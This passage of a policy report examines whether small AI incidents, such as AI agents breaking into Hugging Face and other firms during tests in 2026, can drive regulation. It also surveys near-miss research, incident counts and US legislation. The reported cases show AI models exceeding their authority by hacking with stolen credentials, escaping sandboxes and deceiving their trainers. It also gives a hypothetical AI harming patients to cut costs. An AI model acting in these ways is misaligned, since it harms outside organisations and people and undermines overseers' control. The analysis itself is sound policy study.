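People can also start to see a familiar kind of incident differently. On 22 June 1969, an oil slick on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland caught fire, burned for about half an hour and did roughly $50,000 of damage. The river had burned about a dozen times since 1868. A fire in 1912 killed five people, and one in 1952 did more than $1.3 million of damage, but neither became a national issue. The 1969 fire became a symbol of water pollution, and campaigners cited it in the years before Congress passed the Clean Water Act of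 1972. *Time* magazine illustrated its story about the 1969 fire with a photograph of the 1952 one, because nobody seems to have photographed the flames in 1969.

A century of fires on Cleveland's Cuyahoga River had changed little, so accumulation alone doesn't explain the response to the 1969 fire. The public mood had changed. An oil spill off Santa Barbara, California, had been national news that January, and Cleveland's voters had already approved $100 million in borrowing to clean up the river. The city's mayor, Carl Stokes, took reporters along the river the day after the fire. People now saw the fires as pollution, whereas earlier generations had accepted them as a normal part of doing business. The older fires then became evidence, because a dozen fires made a bigger scandal than one. Small AI incidents that have no political effect today could help campaigners later in the same way,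 if somebody keeps a record of them.

### Why near misses can make people feel safer

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, of Georgetown University's business school, have studied how people react to near misses, which they define as events in which luck prevented harm, such as a bomb failing to go off. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), they argued that managers tend to judge near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards, although the calculated risk has not changed.

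They and a colleague tested this on ordinary hazards in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011). In the first study, about 100 people imagined that they had just bought a house in a hurricane-prone area and decided whether to buy flood insurance. One group learned nothing about past near misses, another learned of one the previous year, and a third learned of near misses in each of the past three seasons (ASIS International, *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations*, 2011). People who knew of a near miss bought less insurance, and some bought none (Newswise, *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*). In a second study, people who knew of a near miss were also less willing to evacuate. Experts in risk and natural disasters made the same mistake.

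The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that *almost* happened. The pattern appeared in decisions about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who read about a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than people who read about none, but this didn't happen when the description included obvious damage. In *Close encounters*, Dillon writes that near misses seem to change how bad people think a disaster would be more than how likely they think it is.

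These studies mostly measured choices about imaginary situations, and the evidence from real ones is mixed. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* cites research on the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, which found that residents who had suffered little damage tended to expect little damage from the aftershocks. But Dillon mentions a 1998 study of South Carolinians who had evacuated in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which then missed them. The false alarm had only a minor effect on their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

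A short run of harmless incidents should reassure people only modestly. Suppose someone thinks an AI company's safeguards are equally likely to be perfect, always stopping an incident from becoming a disaster, or weak, failing 5% of the time. If ten incidents then pass harmlessly, their confidence that the safeguards are perfect should rise only from 50% to about 63%, because weak safeguards would also prevent disaster in all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). If the safeguards are weak and the number of incidents grows to 100 a year, we should expect about five disasters a year.

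Each incident carries the bad news that the system can fail this way and the good news that the failure was contained. The signal Slovic describes comes from the bad news, and the false reassurance Dillon and Tinsley describe comes from giving the good news too much weight. With AI, the two will often come from different people. When a test model escapes its sandbox and an engineer shuts it down, the developer can say the monitoring worked, and a critic can say it was luck that the engineer was there. Often only the developer has the logs that would show who is right.

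These experiments are also relevant to AI companies. Tinsley and colleagues note that before the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* disaster, other wells in the Gulf of Mexico had leaked without exploding, partly because nobody happened to be welding nearby. The staff who see most AI near misses are best placed to learn from them, but may also be most at risk of getting used to them.

### How many AI incidents are there?

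The two best-known tallies of AI incidents differ widely. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, collects alleged harms or near harms to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Members of the public submit news reports, and editors decide which ones describe the same incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports on 13 October 2025. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, or about 19 a month, up 56% from 2023.

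The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in news from around the world. Its definition of an incident includes injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. It also tracks hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to such harm. The monitor recorded about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018, more than 500 a month by late 2023, and a peak of 844 in early 2024, according to *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025). The count for that peak month was about 70% of the total the other database had collected by October 2025.

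Neither count measures how dangerous AI is. Abraham and colleagues explain that a rising count can mean that AI causes harm more often each time somebody uses it, that people use it more, or that the press reports more of the harm. As a formula:

reported incidents = uses × harm per use × share of harms reported

Suppose that AI agents carry out a million tasks a month, that one task in 10,000 does harm, and that the press reports a tenth of those harms. Two years later, agents carry out 20 million tasks a month, one in 40,000 does harm, and the press reports a fifth.

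| | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 1 million | 20 million |
| Harm per task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Actual harms a month | 100 | 500 |
| Share reported | 10% | 20% |
| Reported incidents a month | 10 | 100 |

Incident counts are easy to dispute. In the example, a campaigner can truthfully say that reported incidents have risen tenfold, while a company truthfully says that its agents have become four times safer. The number of people harmed, which is probably what matters most to a legislator, has risen fivefold, but nobody has published that figure.

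### Sorting incidents from rare to endemic

Public health agencies have to make decisions from poor data all the time, and Abraham and colleagues borrow their methods. They propose sorting each type of AI incident into one of six phases:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have gone unnoticed.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents happen now and then, at a low rate for the amount of use.
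3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use, and nobody has effective controls.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: incidents have levelled off at a high rate and have become routine.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. Rare and mitigated: controls work well, though some risk remains.

A type of incident can also return to an earlier phase, for instance if a safeguard stops working. Each phase is supposed to suggest a different response, from early-warning monitoring to mandatory reporting, audits and continuing enforcement.

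Abraham and colleagues tried the method on self-driving cars because California makes companies report collisions and test mileage, which lets researchers compare press-based data with official records. The AI Incident Database had 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and none in 57% of the months. On average, an incident appeared in the database 170 days after it happened. If the danger doubled every four months, as in the fast case of the earlier toy model, it would grow to more than two and a half times its size during that delay. They concluded that no statistical model could reliably identify the phase from such data, and recommend that a panel of experts judge the phase, using the models as one source of information.

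Deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) were harder to assess because nobody knows how many people make them, so the researchers estimated use from the popularity of eight open-source deepfake programs among software developers. Deepfake incidents seemed to have moved to a new level and stayed there, whereas incidents involving self-driving cars had risen and then fallen.

Such a judgement can itself make news. In early 2026 a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported that a study had found such fraud on an "industrial scale". The post was not a formal study, and Abraham and colleagues take the episode as a sign of how much people want these judgements and how much care is needed in making them. An official declaration that a type of AI incident had entered "rapid expansion" could give a gradual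 trend a date and a headline. But calling it "endemic" might have the opposite effect, because people could take the word to mean they have to live with the problem.

### When have scattered harms led to laws?

Road deaths are usually too scattered to focus attention, but drunk driving became an exception. In 1980 Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in California after a drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter. The group opened chapters across the country and brought bereaved parents to legislative hearings, where they could also cite official statistics on fatal crashes. In 1984, though no single crash had prompted it, Congress pressed the states to raise the drinking age to 21 by threatening to withhold highway money.

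Several things seem to have given these deaths a combined political effect. They had the same cause, people had a common name for it, and there was a public tally. The victims were identifiable, and an organisation linked one family's loss to the next. Researchers have not tested these conditions systematically, and one successful campaign is not evidence of how many similar ones failed. The conditions do fit the AI cases fairly well.

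In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. The harm had a familiar name, and one of the law's best-known supporters, Elliston Berry, was 14 when a classmate circulated fake nude pictures of her. In October 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots that requires operators, among other things, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Parents who had lost teenagers to suicide had sued two chatbot companies and testified to Congress. Both governments adopted binding rules without one large disaster, but the rules dealt only with the harm that had accumulated and did not limit how capable AI systems could become.

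Self-driving taxis in San Francisco show that many small incidents can have little effect by themselves. By August 2023 the city's fire department had recorded more than 50 cases that year of the cars obstructing its crews. A state commission still voted that month to let two companies expand their paid services. On 2 October a car from one of them, Cruise, struck a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. The earlier incidents may have made officials readier to act, since the DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine in August, but it suspended the permits only after someone was seriously injured.

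Incidents in which AI systems escape control meet fewer of the conditions. People call them sandbox escapes, rogue agents, misalignment or just hacking, and disagree about whether they have a common cause. The victims so far have mostly been companies, including Hugging Face in July 2026, and companies are unlikely to start a movement even when they attract sympathy.

Opinion surveys give only indirect evidence on whether repeated incidents raise or dull concern. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. The share then barely changed, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, while incident counts kept rising, so the growing number of incidents did not visibly raise or dull concern in those years. But the question combines every worry people have about AI, from jobs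 to deepfakes, so opposite trends could cancel out. A better test would follow the same people over time, or show randomly chosen groups one incident, ten similar ones or ten different ones, and then ask what they wanted the government to do.

### What would mandatory reporting change?

A law that makes companies report incidents would mainly raise the share of harms reported, the last term in the formula. If that share stayed close to 100%, a change in the count would reflect a change in actual harm. Nobody could calculate the harm per use unless companies also reported how much people used their systems, as California requires for self-driving cars. In the example above, full reporting would raise the published count from 100 incidents a month to 500 as soon as the law took effect, although nothing had become more dangerous. The jump might draw attention to the problem, but officials would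 lose credibility if they didn't explain it honestly and somebody else did.

Whether small incidents can replace a large shock depends heavily on what companies have to report. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody, though a near miss can count if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's network and hurt nobody might therefore never be reported, even if it could be a precursor to something worse that the state would want to know about.

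An agency also needs enough staff to read the reports. Cebrian and colleagues simulated a regulator that receives about 42 reports a month on general-purpose AI: 25 from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and 5 from experts. They assumed that users report common problems that do limited damage, while experts report rarer, more serious ones. Dealing with the highest-priority reports first reduced serious risks more than taking them in order of arrival, but it tended to neglect the problems that users reported. Users who got no response could then stop reporting, which would make those problems look rarer than they were. These results depend heavily on the assumptions, but they show a real difficulty in relying on many small incidents. Harms that matter only in large numbers look unimportant one at a time, so a sensible regulator may give each one low priority unless it also looks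 for patterns.

Learning from incidents can also conflict with publicising them. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have been able to report near misses in confidence to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. People are more willing to admit mistakes when they expect no punishment. A similar system for AI could reveal many near misses that companies now keep to themselves, and would help engineers prevent future incidents. It would do less for politics, because the public is less likely to remember a report without a name, a place or a victim. SB 53 will also limit publicity, since the state will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027.

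## What did governments do after the AI incidents of 2026?

In the second half of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. The incidents did little damage compared with the disasters political scientists usually study, but they came close together and got a lot of publicity. They are the closest thing yet to a test of how governments respond to the shocks of a gradual takeoff. By early December, attention to AI had risen quickly and US legislators had written far-reaching bills, but Congress had not passed a law on the safety of advanced AI.

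### The incidents and a resignation

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures by date. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. On 30 July Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. On 5 August Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked a company after a test setup mistake gave it internet access. On 18 September Google reported that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

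The incidents fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well. They were sudden and unusual, and they revealed that greater harm was possible, though the actual harm was limited. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) noted that none of the recently disclosed incidents had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The Google case fits less well because the public learned of it four months late, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked the company about it. A company that decides when to disclose an incident has some control over when the shock comes.

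In the week of 7 September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving the AI industry and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. According to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), Congress reacted more broadly than it had to earlier warnings from company staff. Most of the legislators who called for new rules were Democrats, but some Republicans joined them, including Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate commerce committee. Another Republican, Anna Paulina Luna, wanted the House to hold a special session on AI.

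Coxon's resignation fits Kingdon's looser definition of a focusing event, which includes powerful symbols, better than Birkland's. It does not meet Birkland's definition because it harmed nobody and AI researchers had given similar warnings for years. The resignation may have given legislators a simple way to understand two months of technical disclosures. But it came two months before an election, when legislators had more reason than usual to comment on the news, so it is hard to know how much of the reaction was due to Coxon himself.

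### The response from June to December

The table separates attention from proposals and adoption. It covers only the main steps discussed here, and a dash means that none of them falls in that period.

| 2026 | Attention | Proposals | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to 20 July | – | Draft of the Great American AI Act (June) | Export controls on two Anthropic models (12–30 June); Illinois's SB 315 (6 July) |
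| 21 July to August | – | AI Kill Switch Act (23 July); FRONTIER Act; calls to add containment rules to it | EU postpones its duties for high-risk AI (27 July) |
| September | Reaction to Coxon's resignation; Senate investigation of OpenAI; Senate hearing on rogue agents (30 September); FTC investigation becomes public | Senate draft with a duty of care; Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act; voluntary White House Accord (29 September) | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 |
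| October | – | Bill by Senators Warner, Schatz and Kim; Anthropic's draft bill | – |
| November | Midterm elections (3 November); new House caucus on AI safety; British prime minister blames AI for a cyberattack (30 November) | Outline of a stricter FRONTIER Act (19 November) | Local limits on data centres (3 November); US rule on renting restricted chips abroad (16 November) |
| 1–4 December | Sanders's Senate speech on AI (2 December) | SAFE AI Act draft; MONITOR Act; chip export bills cleared for the annual defence bill | – |

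The proposals column has an entry in every period, but the adoption column is empty for October and the first days of December. Several entries in the adoption column also have little to do with AI systems escaping control.

### What was already under way

Work on many of the measures in the table began before 21 July, so OpenAI's disclosure can't have caused them, although the incidents might have sped them up or changed their content.

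Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) says that New York and Illinois have since replicated California's SB 53, the 2025 law on safety frameworks and incident reports. The spread of California's law to other states explains SB 315 better than any shock in July does.

California enacted two laws after the incidents, but legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse reports that SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models by January 2028, and that AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029. The incidents may have made it easier for Governor Newsom to sign the bills, but they did not lead him to accept the shutdown requirement from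 SB 1047, which neither law includes.

The European Union loosened its rules the same summer. The National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. The European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, so this was not a reaction to the incidents either. The delay also doesn't mean that the EU ignored the incidents, because the postponed duties depend mostly on what people use an AI system for and were never the EU's main protection against agents that escape a test.

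An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack may not have prompted it.

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on dangerous models and would require developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits. Its introduction is harder to date. Crowell & Moring says that its sponsors introduced it in June. But the House generally numbers bills in the order they arrive, and this one is H.R. 9925, while the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July, is H.R. 9917. The FRONTIER Act therefore probably arrived on or after 23 July. The June date may come from an earlier draft. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep.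 Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, which the same sponsors circulated in June. The idea therefore predates the disclosure, though the bill was probably introduced just after it.

### Did a resignation produce a Senate bill?

Cruz was negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune. LaCasse relays a Semafor report of 10 September in which people with knowledge of the talks said Coxon's resignation was the main motivation for the bill. This is the clearest claim that an event led to a proposal.

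But Thune had been working on the bill long before Coxon resigned, according to his comments to Reuters in late July. The two accounts are compatible if the resignation made a slow drafting effort urgent. Negotiators also have a reason to connect their bill to the week's biggest story, because that makes the bill look timely.

The draft Senate bill was fairly strong. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the bill would also have let the government stop the release of unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

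On 10 September, Semafor's sources expected the senators to introduce the bill as early as the following week. By 29 September the talks were at a standstill, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said the parties still had no agreement and the committee could not take up the bill until after the election. In the terms of Herweg and her colleagues, Coxon's resignation may have helped open an agenda window, but the senators lacked the agreement they needed to use a decision window.

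### What the incidents changed

The incidents more clearly affected what legislators wanted AI laws to say. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a House Democrat, pushed to add rules on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) links his proposal directly to the attack on Hugging Face. This is a small example of what Kingdon's followers call coupling, because Subramanyam attached a new problem to an existing bill.

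Other proposals closely match the incidents. Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators. A new House caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members from both parties, plans to investigate the causes of AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Legislators probably wouldn't have chosen these subjects in 2026 if AI agents had not been breaking into companies.

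Hawley also opened an investigation into OpenAI, sent Sam Altman 16 questions and held a hearing on 30 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Altman had first testified to Congress five and a half months after ChatGPT's release. This comparison slightly exaggerates how much more responsive Congress was in 2026, because its members were already familiar with AI and Altman declined to attend the September hearing.

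Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that senators at the hearing interpreted the same incidents differently. Hawley compared AI agents to any other product whose maker should pay for the harm it does. Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards. Hawley's fellow Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to stay ahead of China. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, used the hearing to urge support for a bill he and Hawley had first introduced a year earlier, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI.

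The number of bills is weaker evidence that the incidents had an effect. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens by mid-September, but some were meant to help the industry grow, and some came before the incidents. A better test would be to count the bills about loss of control in each month of 2025 and 2026 and check whether the number jumped after July.

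The incidents may also have affected Congress through the AI companies. On 9 September OpenAI began asking legislators for mandatory national safety rules, partly because of what its own agents had done. In October Anthropic was circulating a draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a judge to suspend a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, meaning over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt. No other part of the government could suspend a model. In June the department had forced Anthropic, without asking a judge, to withdraw its models, so the draft would give the government a new power while limiting one it had already used against the company. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, thought the draft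 reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration preferred agreements with companies to new laws. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord, a statement of safety commitments that calls for "layers of controls and audits" at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but no law enforces it, so it counts as a proposal rather than an adopted policy.

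Everett and Gold reported that the Senate talks had stalled by the morning of the White House Accord, before it was signed, so the accord can't explain why they stopped. It may have made them harder to restart, since a voluntary promise can close a policy window by making a problem seem fixed.

The line between voluntary and binding measures is also less clear than it appears in the table. In August the administration showed some companies a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release but did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked to see it, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it. In early December the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in the autumn, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

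*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) suggests that the administration already runs something like a licensing system in practice. If so, companies may follow the "voluntary" rules for fear of another order like the one in June. Outsiders can't easily check whether such a system works, and the next president could abandon it without a vote.

### What were voters voting about?

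In the midterm elections on 3 November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress.

The figure doesn't show how many voters were thinking about rogue agents, because the question combined AI with data centres. Suppose 45% of voters cared a lot about data centres, 20% cared a lot about AI escaping human control, and 9% cared a lot about both. The combined figure would then be 56%, even though 80% of voters didn't care a lot about AI escaping human control.

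Other evidence suggests that data centres were the larger concern. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) found that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia included opposition to data centres in their platforms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes much of the voters' anger to data centres, and reports that well-funded groups in favour of faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. WilmerHale lists job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, but not rogue agents, as the AI issues that candidates campaigned on.

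AI may not have decided many races. Voters can call it a major factor and still vote as they would have without it. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), large majorities of voters opposed data centres in their own communities, but this was not their top issue. Another CBS News analysis (2026) attributed the result mainly to the economy and dissatisfaction with Trump.

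The election could still matter a great deal for AI policy, whatever caused the result. The Senate draft in September and Anthropic's draft in October would both have overridden state AI laws. After the election, Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws. All three main bills on frontier AI in early December left stronger state laws in place. The incidents had been public for months by then, so the change of majority is a more likely explanation for this shift. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat in line to chair the Senate commerce committee, has opposed overriding state laws.

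Democrats will not be able to pass AI laws alone. Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Democrats also have not agreed on who should be in charge of AI legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become House speaker, had left open the possibility of a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions.

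### Three bills at the end of the year

Hashim and colleagues consider two of the three December bills the strongest that Congress has seen. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
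- The draft SAFE AI Act, by two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies. It would also allow limits on how fast models' capabilities grow.
- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to check companies' work and would set no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If the danger doubled every four months, as in the fast case of the earlier toy model, it would grow about 23-fold in that time.

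These bills go well beyond the general calls for action that followed Coxon's resignation, but any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. Bernie Sanders, who introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI, plans to reintroduce it in the new Congress, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*. Other sponsors would have to do the same, including the Democrats Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, whose October bill on AI risk management appears in PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

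### Why chip controls moved faster

The AI measures closest to becoming federal law in early December were about chip sales to China. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Eastland reports that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach three export control bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three bills had a good chance of passing with it.

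On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a binding rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad.

The chip bills had several advantages that the AI safety bills lacked. Their sponsors had been working on them for months, and both parties' leaders in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill, which Congress was almost certain to pass. The scandal also damaged their main opponent, Nvidia, which a year earlier had led a successful campaign, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from the defence bill. The attack on Hugging Face embarrassed OpenAI, but it did not weaken the people in the White House and Congress who opposed AI safety rules. This comparison of two cases can't show which advantage mattered most, but it fits Kingdon's theory well.

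### An attack in Britain and a week of outages

On 24 November WilmerHale suggested that a high-profile cyberattack using AI could speed up legislation in the United States. Two days later, attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits system. The department took down its online services as a precaution but kept making payments.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI had enabled the attack. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, reports that Downing Street said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools. Neither said whether human hackers had used AI as an aid or an AI agent had carried out the attack.

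Within days, the British government ordered an investigation and a rapid review of cyber defences across departments, and Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). He also wants an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. These steps put AI on the agenda but impose no binding rules on developers. The government also plans to pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it introduced a year before the attack.

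In the United States, the disruptions most people noticed in November apparently had nothing to do with AI agents. Within about a week, computer failures halted air travel, interrupted some JPMorgan banking services and cut off Microsoft email. On 17 November the country's top homeland security official blamed ageing computer systems, not cyberattacks. Sanders still mentioned disruptions to air travel, banking and email alongside AI-assisted attacks in his Senate speech on 2 December.

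Even if the official was right and AI did not cause the outages, they could still make AI more salient, because people who had read about rogue agents for four months had a ready explanation when their bank's app stopped working. The effect of the real incidents would then be harder to measure, since part of any rise in public concern after mid-November could come from outages that are not evidence that AI is dangerous.

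### Two readings of the same five months

A fair amount of evidence suggests that gradual AI progress can still move governments to act. Epoch AI's capabilities index rose in nearly a straight line through 2026, yet AI systems caused a series of widely reported shocks. Officials responded even though the incidents caused no reported deaths. Within five months, a Republican senator had held a hearing on rogue agents, leading companies had asked for regulation, and members of both parties had backed a draft that would let the government limit the pace of AI development. This response counts against the strong form of premise 2 and against the idea that people would quickly get used to AI incidents.

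A sceptic can point to the adoption column. More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the United States had no national law on frontier AI safety, and the states that had passed such laws were mostly following earlier plans. Companies took some of the most concrete steps. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported one on 30 November. Anthropic said the delay would last at least six weeks, though a company can end such a delay whenever it likes.

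It is too early to choose between these readings. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its first COVID-19 law less than seven weeks after the first reported US case. The AI incidents clearly did not have that kind of effect. But Congress took almost 17 months to pass its oil-spill law after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, which is one of the best-known cases of a disaster changing policy. By Birkland's two-year standard, the period for judging the response to the attack on Hugging Face runs until July 2028, and less than a fifth of it had passed by early December 2026.

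## Does policy made after a shock address the right problem?

Even if Congress passes an AI law before July 2028, the law may not address the danger the 2026 incidents revealed. People who worry about AI risk were debating this problem long before the incidents. Some expect a warning shot to push governments into strong measures. Others think governments would misread it or respond with measures that do little good.

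### Why some people expect little from warning shots

*Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (Soares, 2022) treats COVID-19 as a test of how governments respond to warnings. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI far more capable than people. In early 2021 he had advised effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, to do all they could to improve government policy on biological risks, as practice for AI. An obvious target was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or contagious. Few people had money at stake in it, and a laboratory leak was one possible cause of the pandemic. Yet by October 2022, Soares wrote, the effort had achieved "approximately nothing". He expected AI to be much harder to restrict, because a large industry profits from building it.

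Soares had some sympathy for the reply that the advisers were too junior in 2021 and would have more influence in a later crisis. But he thought anyone who relied on this had to explain why the same people would be so much more effective by 2041.

COVID-19 is only one case, and commenters on the post listed others that governments had handled better, including the year-2000 computer bug, American help in securing Soviet nuclear weapons, and the tracking of asteroids. COVID-19 was also an unusually hard test, because the gain-of-function research Soares wanted governments to ban might have had nothing to do with the pandemic. By contrast, nobody disputes that AI agents attacked Hugging Face. US policy on gain-of-function research has also changed since 2022. On the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website in 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that the United States seemed inclined to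 stop funding it with public money, though they saw little or no global coordination.

In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, objects to hoping for disasters at all. Her main point, though, is that the cause of a disaster isn't self-evident. Suppose an AI system running intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would reduce costs and suffering. The news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, and relatives might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have lost interest or settled on another explanation.

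Elmore thinks a warning shot works on a person only under three conditions:

1. It provides evidence that the person already knows would confirm that AI is dangerous and needs urgent action.
2. The person can recognise the evidence quickly.
3. It points to an appropriate next step.

By this standard, even experts have missed warnings. Elmore says that before ChatGPT, everyone in AI safety agreed that an AI deceiving its trainers would be a reason to shut everything down. When this happened in an Anthropic experiment, experts argued about whether it was what they had feared. The writer Gwern made a similar point about Sydney, a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. He called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because someone else can always describe the same event as a minor bug.

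The attack on Hugging Face avoided much of the confusion in Elmore's hospital story, because OpenAI identified its own models as the cause five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. But it didn't meet her third condition, because senators who accepted the same facts at the September hearing still disagreed about what to do next.

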